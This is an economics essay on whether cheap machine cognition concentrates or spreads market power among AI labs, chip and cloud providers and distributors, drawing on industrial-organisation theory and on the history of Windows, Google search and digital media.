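At a running cost of $25, everyone would still choose the stronger model if both sold at cost. But its maker would earn only $5 per customer by charging $30, and it makes more by charging $40 and losing a quarter of its customers. The market then has room for more than one seller, though the number is still limited. At a running cost of $40, buyers disagree about which model is the better deal at cost, so Shaked and Sutton's condition fails. Any number of sellers of different qualities could then find customers, provided they could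 pay their fixed costs. Models that reason for longer on hard questions move the industry in this direction, because some of their extra quality comes from spending more to run them.

### The race to spend more

Shaked and Sutton take the quality of each product as given. Sutton later asked how much firms would choose to spend on it, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). If entering a market has a fixed price, a larger market has room for more firms. Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, give a simple version of his formula:

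number of firms = √(market size ÷ cost of entry)

With an entry cost of $1 billion, a $16 billion market has room for four firms and a $100 billion market for ten.

But firms can also choose to spend more to attract customers from their rivals. Suppose an extra $1 billion of training would win a laboratory another 10% of the market for a year. If the market's total margins are $5 billion a year, the laboratory gains only $500 million and loses money on the investment. If they are $50 billion, it gains $5 billion. Every laboratory can make the same calculation, so they all spend more, and those that can't keep up leave. Economists call this spending an endogenous sunk cost, because the firms' rivalry determines how large it is. In Ford and Stern's numerical example, the number of firms rises to about three and then slowly falls as the market keeps growing.

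Buyers still benefit in that example, because quality rises faster than price. The firms compete away their profits by improving the product, whereas Athey and Scott Morton's monopolist keeps its profits. Concentration is therefore much less worrying while the firms keep competing than it would be if one firm won and could stop spending on improvements.

Evidence from older industries mostly supports the theory. Sutton compared twenty food and drink markets in six countries, and Berry and Waldfogel (2003), in *Product Quality and Market Size*, compared restaurants and daily newspapers across American cities. A better restaurant mainly needs better ingredients and more staff for each meal, while a better newspaper needs more reporters however many copies it sells. Larger cities had a wider range of restaurants, each with a small share of the market. They also had better newspapers, but their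 newspaper markets did not split up in the same way. In British manufacturing, Symeonidis found that larger markets were less concentrated where entry costs were fixed, but that this did not hold in industries that spent heavily on research or advertising.

The AI market has so far looked more like the newspaper market. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for the whole generative AI market in 2023, and OpenAI alone earned over four times as much in 2025. Yet the number of leading laboratories has not risen. Korinek and Vipra listed four in late 2024, and Goldstein and Salib counted "three—maybe three and a half" in 2026. Sutton's theory predicts this pattern, but two years is a short time, and the race could be only one of several causes.

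### Where the assumptions may fail

The limit on the number of sellers holds only if buyers agree about which model is better. Demirer and colleagues found that no single model led in every use. If programmers prefer one model and novelists another at the same price, both makers can survive, and a larger market can support more such specialities. How many survive depends on whether general models keep improving at everything, since a specialist in legal work is secure only until a general model does that work better.

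Specialists can also add private data, such as a manufacturer's production records, to someone else's model. This creates more sellers of applications, but they may still depend on a few model makers. Some customers want a cheaper, simpler model, but that doesn't help competitors much, because the leading laboratory can sell one too. Shaked and Sutton note that their limit on the number of firms still holds when each firm sells several products.

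A free competitor can also reduce the leader's revenue without taking any of its customers. In the first example, the weaker model was free and had no customers, but it kept the stronger model's price down to $30, the smallest amount by which any buyer valued the improvement. If the free model closes half the gap in quality, the improvement is worth only $15 to $25, so the price falls to $15 and the leader's revenue halves. The leader keeps every customer but may no longer be able to pay for its next model. Korinek and Vipra give a similar explanation for Meta's decision to give away its first Llama model. They say the model was clearly behind the best ones and could matter only if it was free.

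Goldstein and Salib expect free and cheap competitors to keep catching up. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months, so matching a $1 billion model would cost about $125 million two years later. They compare this to a railway industry in which the cost of laying track halved at the same rate, so no railway could keep its monopoly for long.

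*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a scenario between these outcomes. Closed models remain the best and can be profitable, but only as luxury products for the minority of customers who need them, while open models do most routine work at prices the leaders can't match. This requires buyers' needs to differ by much more than in the first example, or the best models to cost much more to run. A few firms would still control the most capable models, but they would have to recover the cost of training from far fewer customers. If they had borrowed to build data centres for the whole market, revenue from those customers might not cover the debt.

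## The case that power moves to whatever stays scarce

A company that uses a free or very cheap model still needs machines to run it on and a way to reach customers. People who hold the third view expect whoever owns these to collect much of what the model makers lose.

Economists call two products complements if people use them together, so that a lower price for one raises demand for the other. When flights to Miami get cheaper, more people want hotel rooms there, and the hotels can charge more. If cheaper machine cognition has the same effect on its complements, who gains depends on who owns them.

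### Why inventors often lose the profits

Teece (1986), in *Profiting from technological innovation*, tried to explain why companies that invent something often earn little from it while customers and imitators benefit. Part of his answer is how easily others can copy the invention, which, according to his *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, depends mainly on the nature of the technology and how well patents and other legal protections work. The other part is who owns the complementary assets, meaning whatever else it takes to make and sell the invention, such as factories, a sales network or a trusted brand. If copying is easy, the inventor has to compete with imitators who need the same complementary assets, so the owner of those assets can choose among the firms and keep most of the profit.

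The assets must be hard to obtain. Anyone can hire a delivery van, so owning one gives no such power. For example, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj write in *Old Moats for New Models* that brands and distribution have kept Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk dominant in synthetic insulin more than two decades after their formulation patents expired.

Researchers who apply Teece's theory to AI reach opposite conclusions. Azoulay and his co-authors list six complementary assets: compute, the capacity to serve models to many users, safety procedures, benchmarks, private training data and the data that users generate. They expect a few large technology companies to control these and confine newcomers to building applications. Christian Catalini, an innovation researcher at MIT who once worked for Meta, thinks many of the important assets will belong to the companies that use AI. A hospital or a bank has its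 own records and can see whether the AI's work turned out to be right. He therefore expects many specialised models to compete.

The disagreement is mostly about who owns the complements. If the leading laboratories own them, they keep their power even after models become interchangeable, and the third view leads to the same conclusion as the second.

### Making a complement cheap

Companies can also create this situation on purpose. The programmer Joel Spolsky wrote the best-known version of this business rule in *Strategy Letter V* (2002): "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." A product is commoditised when its versions are so alike that sellers can compete only on price.

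IBM built its personal computer from standard parts and published the details of how they fitted together. Many companies began making memory cards and printers for it, so these became cheap and more people bought PCs. But IBM had licensed its operating system from Microsoft, which had kept the right to license it to others. When hundreds of companies copied the IBM machine, Microsoft sold them the same system. PCs became a commodity too, and the profit went to Microsoft.

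A company can also apply the rule to itself by mistake. Sun Microsystems supported free software to sell more of its computers, but it also promoted Java, a programming language designed to let the same program run on any machine. Spolsky thought promoting Java was a blunder, because it gave customers less reason to buy a computer from Sun.

### How competition among models changes the split

Suppose a small business pays $100 a month for automated bookkeeping. The service needs a model, which costs $10 a month to run, and a distribution channel, the accounting software where the business already keeps its books. If we assume the channel costs nothing to run, $90 is left to share.

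Suppose a customer pays $100 for a service that costs $10 to run. With one model maker and one channel owner, neither can sell the service without the other, so if they bargain as equals, each makes $45. Then four more companies offer equally good models. The channel owner can make the five compete until the price of a model falls to its $10 running cost, leaving the channel owner with the whole $90. The customer still pays $100, because there is still only one channel.

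| Model makers | Channels | Customer pays | Model makers' profit | Channel owners' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $100 | $45 | $45 |
| 5 | 1 | $100 | $0 | $90 |
| 1 | 5 | $100 | $90 | $0 |
| 5 | 5 | $10 | $0 | $0 |

Customers get the full benefit only when both layers are competitive.

A model maker can avoid this by being better than the others. If customers would pay $120 instead of $100 for the service when it uses a particular model, that model's maker can bargain for some of the extra $20, but no more. The newsletter Interconnects argued in 2026 that programming was the first large market where customers would keep paying a substantial premium for the best models.

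In this example a cheaper model brings in no new customers, because every business values the service at exactly $100. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 businesses, and the values they place on the service are spread evenly from nothing to $100. Suppose also that the model and the channel cost nothing to run, and that their owners set prices separately. Each owner will charge about $33. A third of the businesses will buy at the total price of $67, and each owner will earn about $11,000 a month. If competition then drives the model's price to zero, the channel owner does best by raising its own price to $50. Half the businesses now buy, and the channel owner earns $25,000 a month. Customers gain too, since the total price has dropped by $17, but the channel owner's income has more than doubled.

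Model prices appear to be falling in this way. In *A Change in AI Strategy*, Tunguz (2026) reports that token prices fell by 41% while usage rose by 50%. If both figures cover the same customers and months, spending on tokens fell by about 11%. He thinks AI laboratories should respond by controlling the interface that customers use and reselling other companies' models through it.

### Four possible markets

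*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sets out four scenarios based on how interchangeable models will become and how much money it will take to build a competitive one. Gahntz is a Mozilla fellow who writes mainly for European policymakers.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who gains, besides chip and compute providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Little | Application developers and owners of distribution |
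| Brent Crude AI | Yes | A lot | Other owners of infrastructure, and to some extent application developers |
| Specialized Frontiers | Not in specialist fields | Little | Companies with private data and close ties to an industry |
| Big AI | No | A lot | Frontier laboratories and the largest technology companies |

In Generic AI, training and running a capable model becomes so cheap that models resemble generic drugs. In Brent Crude AI, one company's tokens are as good as another's, but only companies the size of Exxon can afford to produce them. In Specialized Frontiers, general models are largely interchangeable, but particular fields have better models that rivals can't match without the same data. In Big AI, each new generation of models needs more compute, data and capital than the last, and the few laboratories that can keep up earn high profits. Those laboratories could then squeeze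 the profits of the application developers they supply.

Gahntz concludes that "compute and chip providers always win". All four scenarios need machines, but the owners of those machines may not profit. In the Generic AI scenario, for instance, if a task needed only a tenth of the compute it needs now, usage would have to grow more than tenfold for total demand for compute to rise. Even then, the owners would earn high profits only while machines were in short supply.

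For the largest providers, past profits support his view. *赢家通吃，还是百花齐放？* (防冷涂的腊, 2026), a Chinese analysis that draws on OECD data, notes that the leading cloud companies have earned more than their cost of capital for years. It expects profits to be least stable in foundation models, where quality-adjusted prices fell by almost 80% between January 2024 and April 2026.

Smaller providers face more risk. CoreWeave borrows heavily to buy chips, which it rents out. Its shares fell 15.5% in one day in October 2026, when bad inflation figures made higher interest rates more likely, and the yields on some of its bonds rose above 15%. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, did not think the company was in trouble, because very large customers had contracted for most of its future business. But he called a business with this much debt a bet on interest rates as well as on AI.

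Gross profits can make companies that own AI chips look stronger than they are. Tunguz (2026), in *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?*, estimates that specialist cloud companies like CoreWeave receive 28% of the AI industry's gross profit, sellers of inference 24% and applications 40%. The estimate assumes a 40% margin for applications and leaves out chip depreciation, one of the largest costs for companies that own the chips.

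### What the laboratories' valuations require

Gahntz also concludes that only Big AI would justify what investors are paying for the frontier laboratories. In October 2026, according to Patience, some investors expected Anthropic to be worth $1.4–1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public. At 20 times yearly profit, a $1.5 trillion valuation requires $75 billion in profit a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, which was less than the profit it would need. Revenue was still growing by 45% a quarter, so it could soon pass $75 billion a year. But earning that much profit requires prices well above costs, and such prices are hard to sustain if customers regard rival models as equivalent.

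Laboratories may do better under Brent Crude AI than Gahntz suggests. Crude oil is interchangeable, yet companies with cheap wells make a lot of money, because the price has to cover the cost of the most expensive well that the market still needs. Similarly, if a shortage of machines holds the price at $1 per million tokens, a laboratory that can produce a million for $0.50 makes a $0.50 profit. Bertrand competition would eliminate this profit only if rivals had enough machines to serve the laboratory's customers.

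Whether the laboratory keeps the $0.50 depends on who owns its machines. If it rents them, the owner can raise the rent when the lease ends. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, expects these two laboratories to control most of the world's usable compute within a few years, because they earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else. If they do so by paying higher rents, much of the gain goes to the machines' owners. They can keep more of it if they sign long contracts before prices rise or build their own data centres.

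### Meta's two models

In October 2026 Meta released a closed model, Muse Wonder, to compete with the best from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three days later it published the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it as having 816 billion parameters and being able to run on two Apple desktop computers. Many developers can use it for free, though the licence has some commercial restrictions. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Muse Wonder is the more advanced of the two and that Meta wants to keep it proprietary.

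Spolsky's rule explains the free model fairly well. Meta makes its money from advertising in its apps, and cheap AI can improve those apps and fill them with content. Patience points out that Meta has no cloud business or corporate sales force to sell a model, so it loses little revenue by giving one away. He adds that open models hold down what rivals can charge. Azoulay and colleagues had suggested that one "rogue" technology giant might use openness against its rivals in this way, and they named Meta as the likely candidate, though they doubted that it would keep doing so.

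Other companies have similar reasons. The newsletter A Letter a Day interprets Nvidia's $26 billion investment in open-weight models as a defence of its chip business, because the more profit closed laboratories take from their customers, the less those customers can spend on computing. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) estimated the costs and benefits of openness from data on published models. They found that the short-term benefits covered less than half of the costs, so the companies must expect to gain later. That gain need not come from selling a complement, since a company might also publish models to attract researchers or influence technical standards.

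Muse Wonder fits the rule less well. If Meta only wanted models to be cheap, it could have published that one too. Keeping it closed lets Meta charge for it if the best models remain scarce, while its apps still benefit if models become cheap. Patience writes that Meta so far makes no money directly from its open or closed models.

### Does scarcity last?

The main objection to the third view is that the high price of a scarce asset gives everyone else a reason to make more of it. Catalini makes this point about chips and data centres, which rivals can see and investors can pay to build. Microsoft, for example, plans to introduce its third generation of inference chips in 2027, which should make it less dependent on Nvidia.

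The history of the American railways is a reason to doubt that compute providers always win. Catalini recounts that the companies built too many lines and undercut one another for years, and more than 100 of them became insolvent in the financial crisis of 1893. He cites estimates that the railways earned their investors a return of 3.5% in 1890, while the return to society as a whole was 48%. He compares the railways to AI laboratories, but they seem at least as similar to data centres, which also cost a great deal to build and remain usable after their owners go bankrupt.

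Customers who can go elsewhere threaten the owner of a scarce asset even before anyone builds another one. In the 1870s an affiliate of the Pennsylvania Railroad began refining oil, competing with Standard Oil, the railroad's largest oil customer. Standard Oil moved its freight to other lines. The Pennsylvania cut its rates so far that it sometimes paid shippers more in rebates than it charged them for freight. After a strike in 1877 weakened it further, the railroad gave up, and Standard Oil bought the affiliate's assets.

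A collapse caused by overbuilding could concentrate power instead of spreading it. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that after a crash like those of the railways, the dominant companies could absorb their weakened rivals.

The usual reply to the objection is that some assets take many years to copy. The electricity network operator has reportedly told Nscale, which plans a data centre just outside London, that it may have to wait until the 2030s for a grid connection. An asset that earns an extra $2 billion a year brings its owner $4 billion if rivals need two years to copy it, and $20 billion if they need ten. The owner can also use that money to buy into other layers before rivals arrive.

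Private data may be even harder to copy than a power connection. Catalini thinks that old records offer little protection, because others can buy similar ones, but that a company that keeps using AI and checking the results will always have new data that nobody else has. Laws can also create scarcity. If governments set safety requirements that only the largest laboratories can afford to meet, permission to operate becomes scarce, and investors can't create more of it. Azoulay and colleagues mention Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, as a precedent. The market for web services became more concentrated after the law.

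Manidis and Roberts (2026), in *The Commanding Heights*, separate temporary bottlenecks from positions whose owners keep taking a share as the activity around them grows. This distinction is much easier to draw in hindsight. Supporters of the third view do not agree on which assets will last. Manidis and Roberts include the channels through which people around the world will hold digital dollars, while Catalini emphasises companies' own data and Gahntz emphasises chips and compute. Almost any outcome would fit the claim that power goes to whatever is scarce. A forecast that Nvidia's gross margin will still be above 70% in 2031 is more useful because it could prove wrong.

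## What happened in software, search and media

Software, search and media companies could serve one more customer for almost nothing long before anyone sold machine cognition. Their markets therefore offer some evidence on whether low marginal cost spreads power or concentrates it. The relevant questions for each market are what became nearly free, what stayed scarce, why a few sellers came to dominate, and what later weakened them.

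### Windows and its applications

An operating system runs a computer's hardware and supports the applications people use. In 1998 the U.S. government and a group of states sued Microsoft for illegally protecting the monopoly of its Windows operating system. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's November 1999 *Findings of Fact*, Microsoft had held over 90% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible personal computers for a decade, and at least 95% for the last couple of years.

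The court in United States v. Microsoft noted that any company that had written an operating system could produce millions of copies at low cost. This didn't help newcomers attract buyers. People chose an operating system for its applications, and Windows had more than 70,000. Developers wrote for the system with the most users, because an application costs a lot to write and very little to copy.

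Adapting an accounting program to a second operating system might cost a developer $1 million. If one user in a hundred buys the program at $20 a copy, a system with 100 million users brings in $20 million, but one with 3 million users brings in $600,000, which is less than the cost of adapting it. So the developer ignores the smaller system, and people who need accounting software have another reason to buy Windows. The court called this the "applications barrier to entry". It is a network effect, meaning that each user gets more from a product when more people use it.

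A low price couldn't break this circle. The operating system was a very small part of a computer's price, so even a free one saved the buyer little. Switching, meanwhile, meant buying and learning new applications. Linux, which volunteers write and give away, had between 10 and 15 million users, but most of them ran it on servers.

Spending money didn't work either. IBM spent tens of millions of dollars trying to attract developers to its OS/2 Warp system. It also tried to copy part of the interface through which applications work with Windows, but Microsoft kept adding to that interface. At its peak, OS/2 had 10% of the market and about 2,500 applications. IBM stopped trying to compete with Windows in 1996 but kept selling OS/2 to banks and other specialised customers, at about two and a half times the price of Windows 98.

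Microsoft was more worried about Netscape's web browser and Sun's Java, which ran on top of an operating system and offered developers their own set of functions. If developers had written enough good applications for them, users would no longer have cared which operating system was underneath. Microsoft responded by building its own browser into Windows and giving it away, while Netscape was trying to make money from its own. Each extra copy cost Microsoft almost nothing, so in this case low marginal cost helped the leader defend itself.

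In April 2000 the court ruled that Microsoft's market share and the applications barrier together created a presumption of monopoly power, according to the text published by PBS. The judge then ordered Microsoft to split in two. In 2001 an appeals court reversed the breakup order but upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly. Microsoft settled, agreeing to share technical information with competitors and to let computer makers promote rival software.

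No cheaper equivalent ever displaced Windows. The court had considered whether handheld devices or web applications might do so, and expected few people to give up their PCs for them in the foreseeable future. That was right for several years, until smartphones spread and developers followed the users. In 2017 Google's Android passed Windows as the operating system people used most to go online, according to the web statistics company StatCounter.

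Phone makers could use Android for free, which helped it, but Linux had been free on PCs since the early 1990s without threatening Windows. Android succeeded on a new device, where existing Windows applications were worth little. When Microsoft tried to sell its own phone operating system, it had too few applications to attract users and too few users to attract developers.

Windows still leads on desktop computers, though Microsoft long ago lost much of its influence over what developers do. The lawsuit may have contributed to that loss by making Microsoft more cautious about using Windows against young companies such as Google, but there is no good way to tell how much.

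### How Google came to dominate search

Answering one more search query costs very little, and users pay nothing because advertisers fund the service. At first this didn't produce a dominant firm. *Monopoly Power on the Web*, written in 2001, puts the search market's HHI at 1,183 and the combined share of its four largest firms at 58%. Google now has about 90% of the world market, which by itself gives an HHI of over 8,000. The increase is very large, though the two figures may count usage differently.

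Google initially won because its product was better. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, recalls that it offered a clean page and excellent results when AltaVista, HotBot and Lycos were well-known competitors. Those rivals were also free, so Google did not win on price. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government's cases against Google, so he has no reason to overstate the quality of its search engine.

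How Google kept its lead is more controversial. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. He found that in 2020 it handled nearly 90% of American searches, while Microsoft's Bing, in second place, handled about 6%. On mobile devices Google's share was almost 95%. In 2021 Google paid $26 billion to Apple, Samsung, phone carriers and browser makers, mostly to be the default search engine on their products. About half of all American searches went through defaults covered by these contracts.

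The judge also thought that user data reinforced Google's lead. Search engines use data on what people type and which results they click to improve their results. Google collected as much of this data in 13 months as Bing did in more than 17 years. In his account, being the default search engine brought Google more queries, which improved its results and advertising, and the advertising revenue paid for the next default agreement.

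Google replied that people prefer it, that they can switch with a click, and that extra data soon stops making much difference. Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If people prefer Google, little needs fixing. If they never get round to changing a setting, asking them to choose should be enough. If Google's data keeps rivals behind, Google should have to share it.

### Paying people to use Bing

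In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues tested these explanations with a field experiment. In spring 2024 they recruited 2,354 Americans who used Chrome or Edge on a desktop or laptop, and had them install an extension that recorded their searches. The results come from the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months. Before the experiment, 96% of them used Google.

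The researchers divided the Google users at random into four groups:

- The control group received only irrelevant instructions about bookmarks.
- The active-choice group had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and then received help in setting it.
- The default-change group could earn $10 by using Bing for two days. Nobody reminded them to switch back.
- The switch-bonus group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks. They then had to make an active choice, with the same help as the active-choice group.

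Asking people to choose a search engine had almost no effect. Only 1.2% of Google users in the active-choice group switched to Bing. Among the few participants who already used Bing, 14% switched to Google, so a choice screen on every device might even increase Google's share.

Paying people to try Bing had a much larger effect. During the two weeks, Bing's share of searches was 31% among those offered $1, 64% among those offered $10 and 74% among those offered $25. Many people were apparently close to indifferent, while about a quarter wouldn't leave Google even for $25. When the payments ended, 33% of those who had switched chose to stay with Bing. This group differed from the active-choice group only in having used Bing for two weeks. In an exit survey, 66% of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it.

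In the default-change group, 81% took the $10. Two weeks later Bing still had 60% of their searches, and after two months it had 46%. Of those who stayed with Bing, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or hadn't made the effort.

Some people never change a default, even when they would prefer something else. Others would switch if they knew the alternative, but the default keeps them from trying it.

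The researchers also tested how much people care about the quality of results. For half of the people offered $10, the extension secretly reversed the order of the ordinary results on each Bing page. Participants clicked on the top result much less often and rated Bing lower, yet Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop could be due to chance, although the data are also consistent with a drop of up to 9 points.

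Allcott and colleagues then used the results to estimate what various policies would do to the American desktop market, counting only Google and Bing.

| Change | Google's share | Gain or loss per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | – |
| Google shares its search and click data with Bing | 88.9% | +$0.01 |
| Choice screen in Chrome | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Users know both engines, pay attention and can switch without cost | 75.8% | +$5.92 |
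| Bing is the default for two weeks, followed by a choice screen in Chrome | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |

The model behind these estimates is simple. It puts the share of people who never pay attention to their default at 34%. If Chrome's default became Bing, they would all stay with Bing. The other 66% would try it, and 82% of them would go back to Google. Google's share among Chrome users would then be

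0.66 × 0.82 ≈ 54%

This policy hurts users on average, because many of those who never switch back strongly prefer Google. A temporary default avoids most of this harm, because users can try Bing and are then asked to choose.

The table also shows that Google's share would drop from 89% to 76% if users were fully informed and attentive. The 13-point difference comes from defaults and from people's low expectations of Bing. The rest of Google's lead reflects people's preference for it over Bing as the two products exist now. But Google may be better today partly because years as the default gave it more money to improve, and a two-month experiment cannot measure that.

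Bing can't compete by charging less, because Google is already free. Bing could pay people to use it, and already gives them small rewards. Allcott and colleagues estimate that paying each user an extra $10 every two weeks, or $260 a year, would still leave Google with 52% of the market.

The estimate for data sharing comes from Bing's records of 43,991 search terms that had not appeared in the previous year. As more people searched for a term, the top result got better, but each doubling of the data improved it by only about the same small amount. If Bing had all of Google's data, people would click its top result in 24.8% of searches, up from 23.5%.

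A newcomer might gain much more from Google's data than Bing would. If data is proportional to desktop market share, Google has eight times as much as Bing, which is three doublings. A company with a thousandth of Bing's data would be about thirteen doublings behind Google, so Google's data would improve its results more than four times as much as it would improve Bing's. A lack of data could therefore keep new companies out even if it is only a minor problem for Bing.

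Allcott and colleagues call this part of the work speculative because it relies on strong assumptions. The experiment also excluded phones, where switching may be harder, and its participants were younger and better educated than Americans in general. Most of the researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had consulted for Google in litigation.

### What the court ordered

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued that September, set out the remedies, which last six years. Google may no longer sign exclusive contracts for its search engine, its Chrome browser or its AI products. It also cannot require phone makers to take one of these products to get another, or make its payments depend on a placement lasting more than a year. It must share parts of its search index and some user data with qualified competitors, and sell them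 search results and ads while they build their own systems.

The court rejected the government's larger demands. Google keeps Chrome, doesn't have to offer choice screens, and may still pay for default placement if the contract isn't exclusive. The judge feared that a ban on payments would seriously harm, and perhaps cripple, companies that depend on the money.

The experiment supports the court's doubts about choice screens but suggests that sharing data with Bing would change little. It also suggests that changing the default would be the most effective remedy, and the court left the default largely under Google's control. The order also gives competitors parts of the search index, a record of the web that is expensive to build, and the experiment did not measure the effect of sharing it.

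The dispute was still in the courts by late 2026. The enforcers had asked an appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision on payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argued that Google could otherwise use the profits of its illegal conduct to buy future defaults, as Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports. Google wanted the monopoly finding reversed, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

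The DOJ and Google both asked for an appeal hearing as soon as December 9 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Meanwhile, they were still arguing in the lower court about how to carry out the existing order (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). It is too early to say whether the order will help competitors.

In September 2026 another judge refused to break up Google's advertising technology business, where Google had also illegally maintained a monopoly. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, American agencies have now tried three times to break up a large technology company and failed each time. Vaheesan complains that both judges found Google had broken the law but let it keep its competitive weapons.

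The strongest challenge to Google has come from chatbots. The first witness at the remedies hearing described them as a near-term threat, which no witness at the original trial had done. Apple executive Eddy Cue testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because people were asking chatbots instead.

But the court found in 2025 that no rival had taken market share from Google, and that people still rarely used chatbots for the shopping queries that bring in advertising revenue. Google could also build the new product into its old one, as Microsoft had done with the browser. It had added AI-written summaries to its search results, and these had increased American searches by 1.5 to 2%.

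### Why free copying creates stars

Media companies sell the work of many creators, so concentration can occur both among the creators and among the companies that distribute their work.

In the nineteenth century, the economist Alfred Marshall observed that a singer's earnings were limited by the number of people who could hear her voice. Recording and broadcasting removed this limit. In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), Sherwin Rosen explained why small differences in talent then lead to large differences in income. People don't regard several mediocre performances as a substitute for one excellent performance, and a performer does about the same work for a large audience as for a small one.

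In Rosen's model, people pay with their time as well as their money. Suppose a book of quality z has a price of p and takes time worth s to read. If readers pay the same total amount, v, for each unit of quality, then

p = v × z − s

If s is $10 and v is $2, a book of quality 6 sells for $2 and a book of quality 7 sells for $4, so a book that is one-sixth better sells for twice the price. If the cost of supplying another copy rises by $1 for every thousand sold, the weaker author sells 2,000 copies before that cost reaches the price, and the better author sells 4,000. The weaker author makes a profit of $2,000 and the better author makes $8,000.

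If copying becomes a hundred times cheaper, more copies reach the market and v falls to, say, $1.60. The better book sells for $1.20, but its author sells 120,000 copies and makes $72,000. The weaker book is worth $9.60 to readers, but reading it takes $10 worth of their time, so they wouldn't read it even if it were free. Cheaper copying has made the better book's author nine times richer and eliminated the competitor, because readers' time is still scarce.

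People often follow each other's choices, though Rosen assumed they can tell which work is better. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, let more than 14,000 people listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. When participants could see how often others had downloaded each song, the popular songs became even more popular. The researchers ran several separate copies of this market, and different songs became hits in different copies. A star's income can therefore reflect an early lead as well as talent.

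### The dispute over the long tail

In *The Long Tail* (2006), Chris Anderson, then the editor of Wired magazine, predicted that the internet would keep moving demand from hits to a "long tail" of niche products. A shop has limited shelf space, so it stocks what sells best, while an online store can list almost everything. Anderson wrote that about a quarter of Amazon's book sales came from outside its top 100,000 titles, roughly the number that a large bookshop carried.

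Anita Elberse of Harvard Business School checked this against sales data in *Should You Invest in the Long Tail?* (2008). On the music service Rhapsody, which offered more than a million tracks, the top 10% received 78% of plays and the top 1% received 32%. Of the 3.9 million tracks Americans bought as downloads in 2007, 91% sold fewer than 100 copies and 24% sold only one. In home video, the number of titles that sold just a few copies a week nearly doubled between 2000 and 2005. But the biggest hits also became more dominant, as the number of titles that made up the top tenth of sales fell by more than half.

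Anderson replied that percentages were misleading when the catalogue was so large. The top 10% of a million tracks is 100,000 tracks, or about 10,000 albums, which is more than most record shops had room for. By his definition, much of what Elberse counted as hits was already in the tail.

His point is fair if the question is whether listeners have more choice, but Elberse's figures matter more for economic power, because income depends on how many copies each creator sells. Someone who sells one copy of a song has reached the market but gained no power from it. A store that offers millions of such songs can still make money from them together.

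### Hits from unexpected sources

Cheap production had a more encouraging effect than cheap distribution. Joel Waldfogel, an economist at the University of Minnesota, studied what happened after digital tools made recording and releasing music much cheaper. He found that the quality of new music didn't decline, even though piracy cut American spending on recorded music by about half in the decade after 1999. He measured quality by critics' later lists of the best albums and by how long people kept buying and playing each year's music.

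He attributes this to the difficulty of predicting hits. If one album in ten succeeds and nobody can tell which, releasing 100 albums yields 10 successes and releasing 300 yields 30. If record companies could predict success perfectly, they would already have released the best 100, and the other 200 would add little. *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2018) reports that the number of new recordings tripled between 2000 and 2008. It estimates that this benefited listeners nearly twenty times as much as it would have with perfect prediction.

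Many of the additional successes came from people the established companies had passed over. Independent labels' share of Billboard's best-selling albums rose from about an eighth in 2001 to about a third in 2010. Self-published books went from almost none of USA Today's bestseller listings to about a tenth by the mid-2010s.

This is consistent with Elberse, because a few works can take most of the sales while more people have a chance of making one of them. Waldfogel's evidence shows that cheap production weakened the companies that used to decide what the public would see. It doesn't show that income became more equal among creators. In live music, income became less equal. Alan Krueger found that the top 1% of performers' share of American concert revenue rose from 26% in 1982 to 56% in 2003.

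### Creators and platforms

Competition can increase among creators even when there is very little among the platforms that sell their work. In 2009, when self-publishing was starting to grow, Amazon sold nearly 90% of American e-books. The Kindle had made Amazon the obvious place to buy them, and customers who had built up a library there had a reason to stay. Authors no longer needed a publisher's approval, but they depended heavily on Amazon to sell their books.

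Amazon's share of the e-book market fell after Apple opened its own bookstore in 2010. A federal court found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise e-book prices, which left Amazon unable to undercut Apple.

A large platform doesn't necessarily make much money. Spotify has about a third of the world's paying music subscribers, but it didn't report a full-year profit until 2024. It pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the owners of the music. Three record companies own most of the popular recordings, and they have a strong bargaining position because subscribers would leave a service that lacked those recordings. The companies have lost much of their control over new music, but they still own their old catalogues, which nobody else can legally copy without permission.

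### What low marginal cost does and doesn't explain

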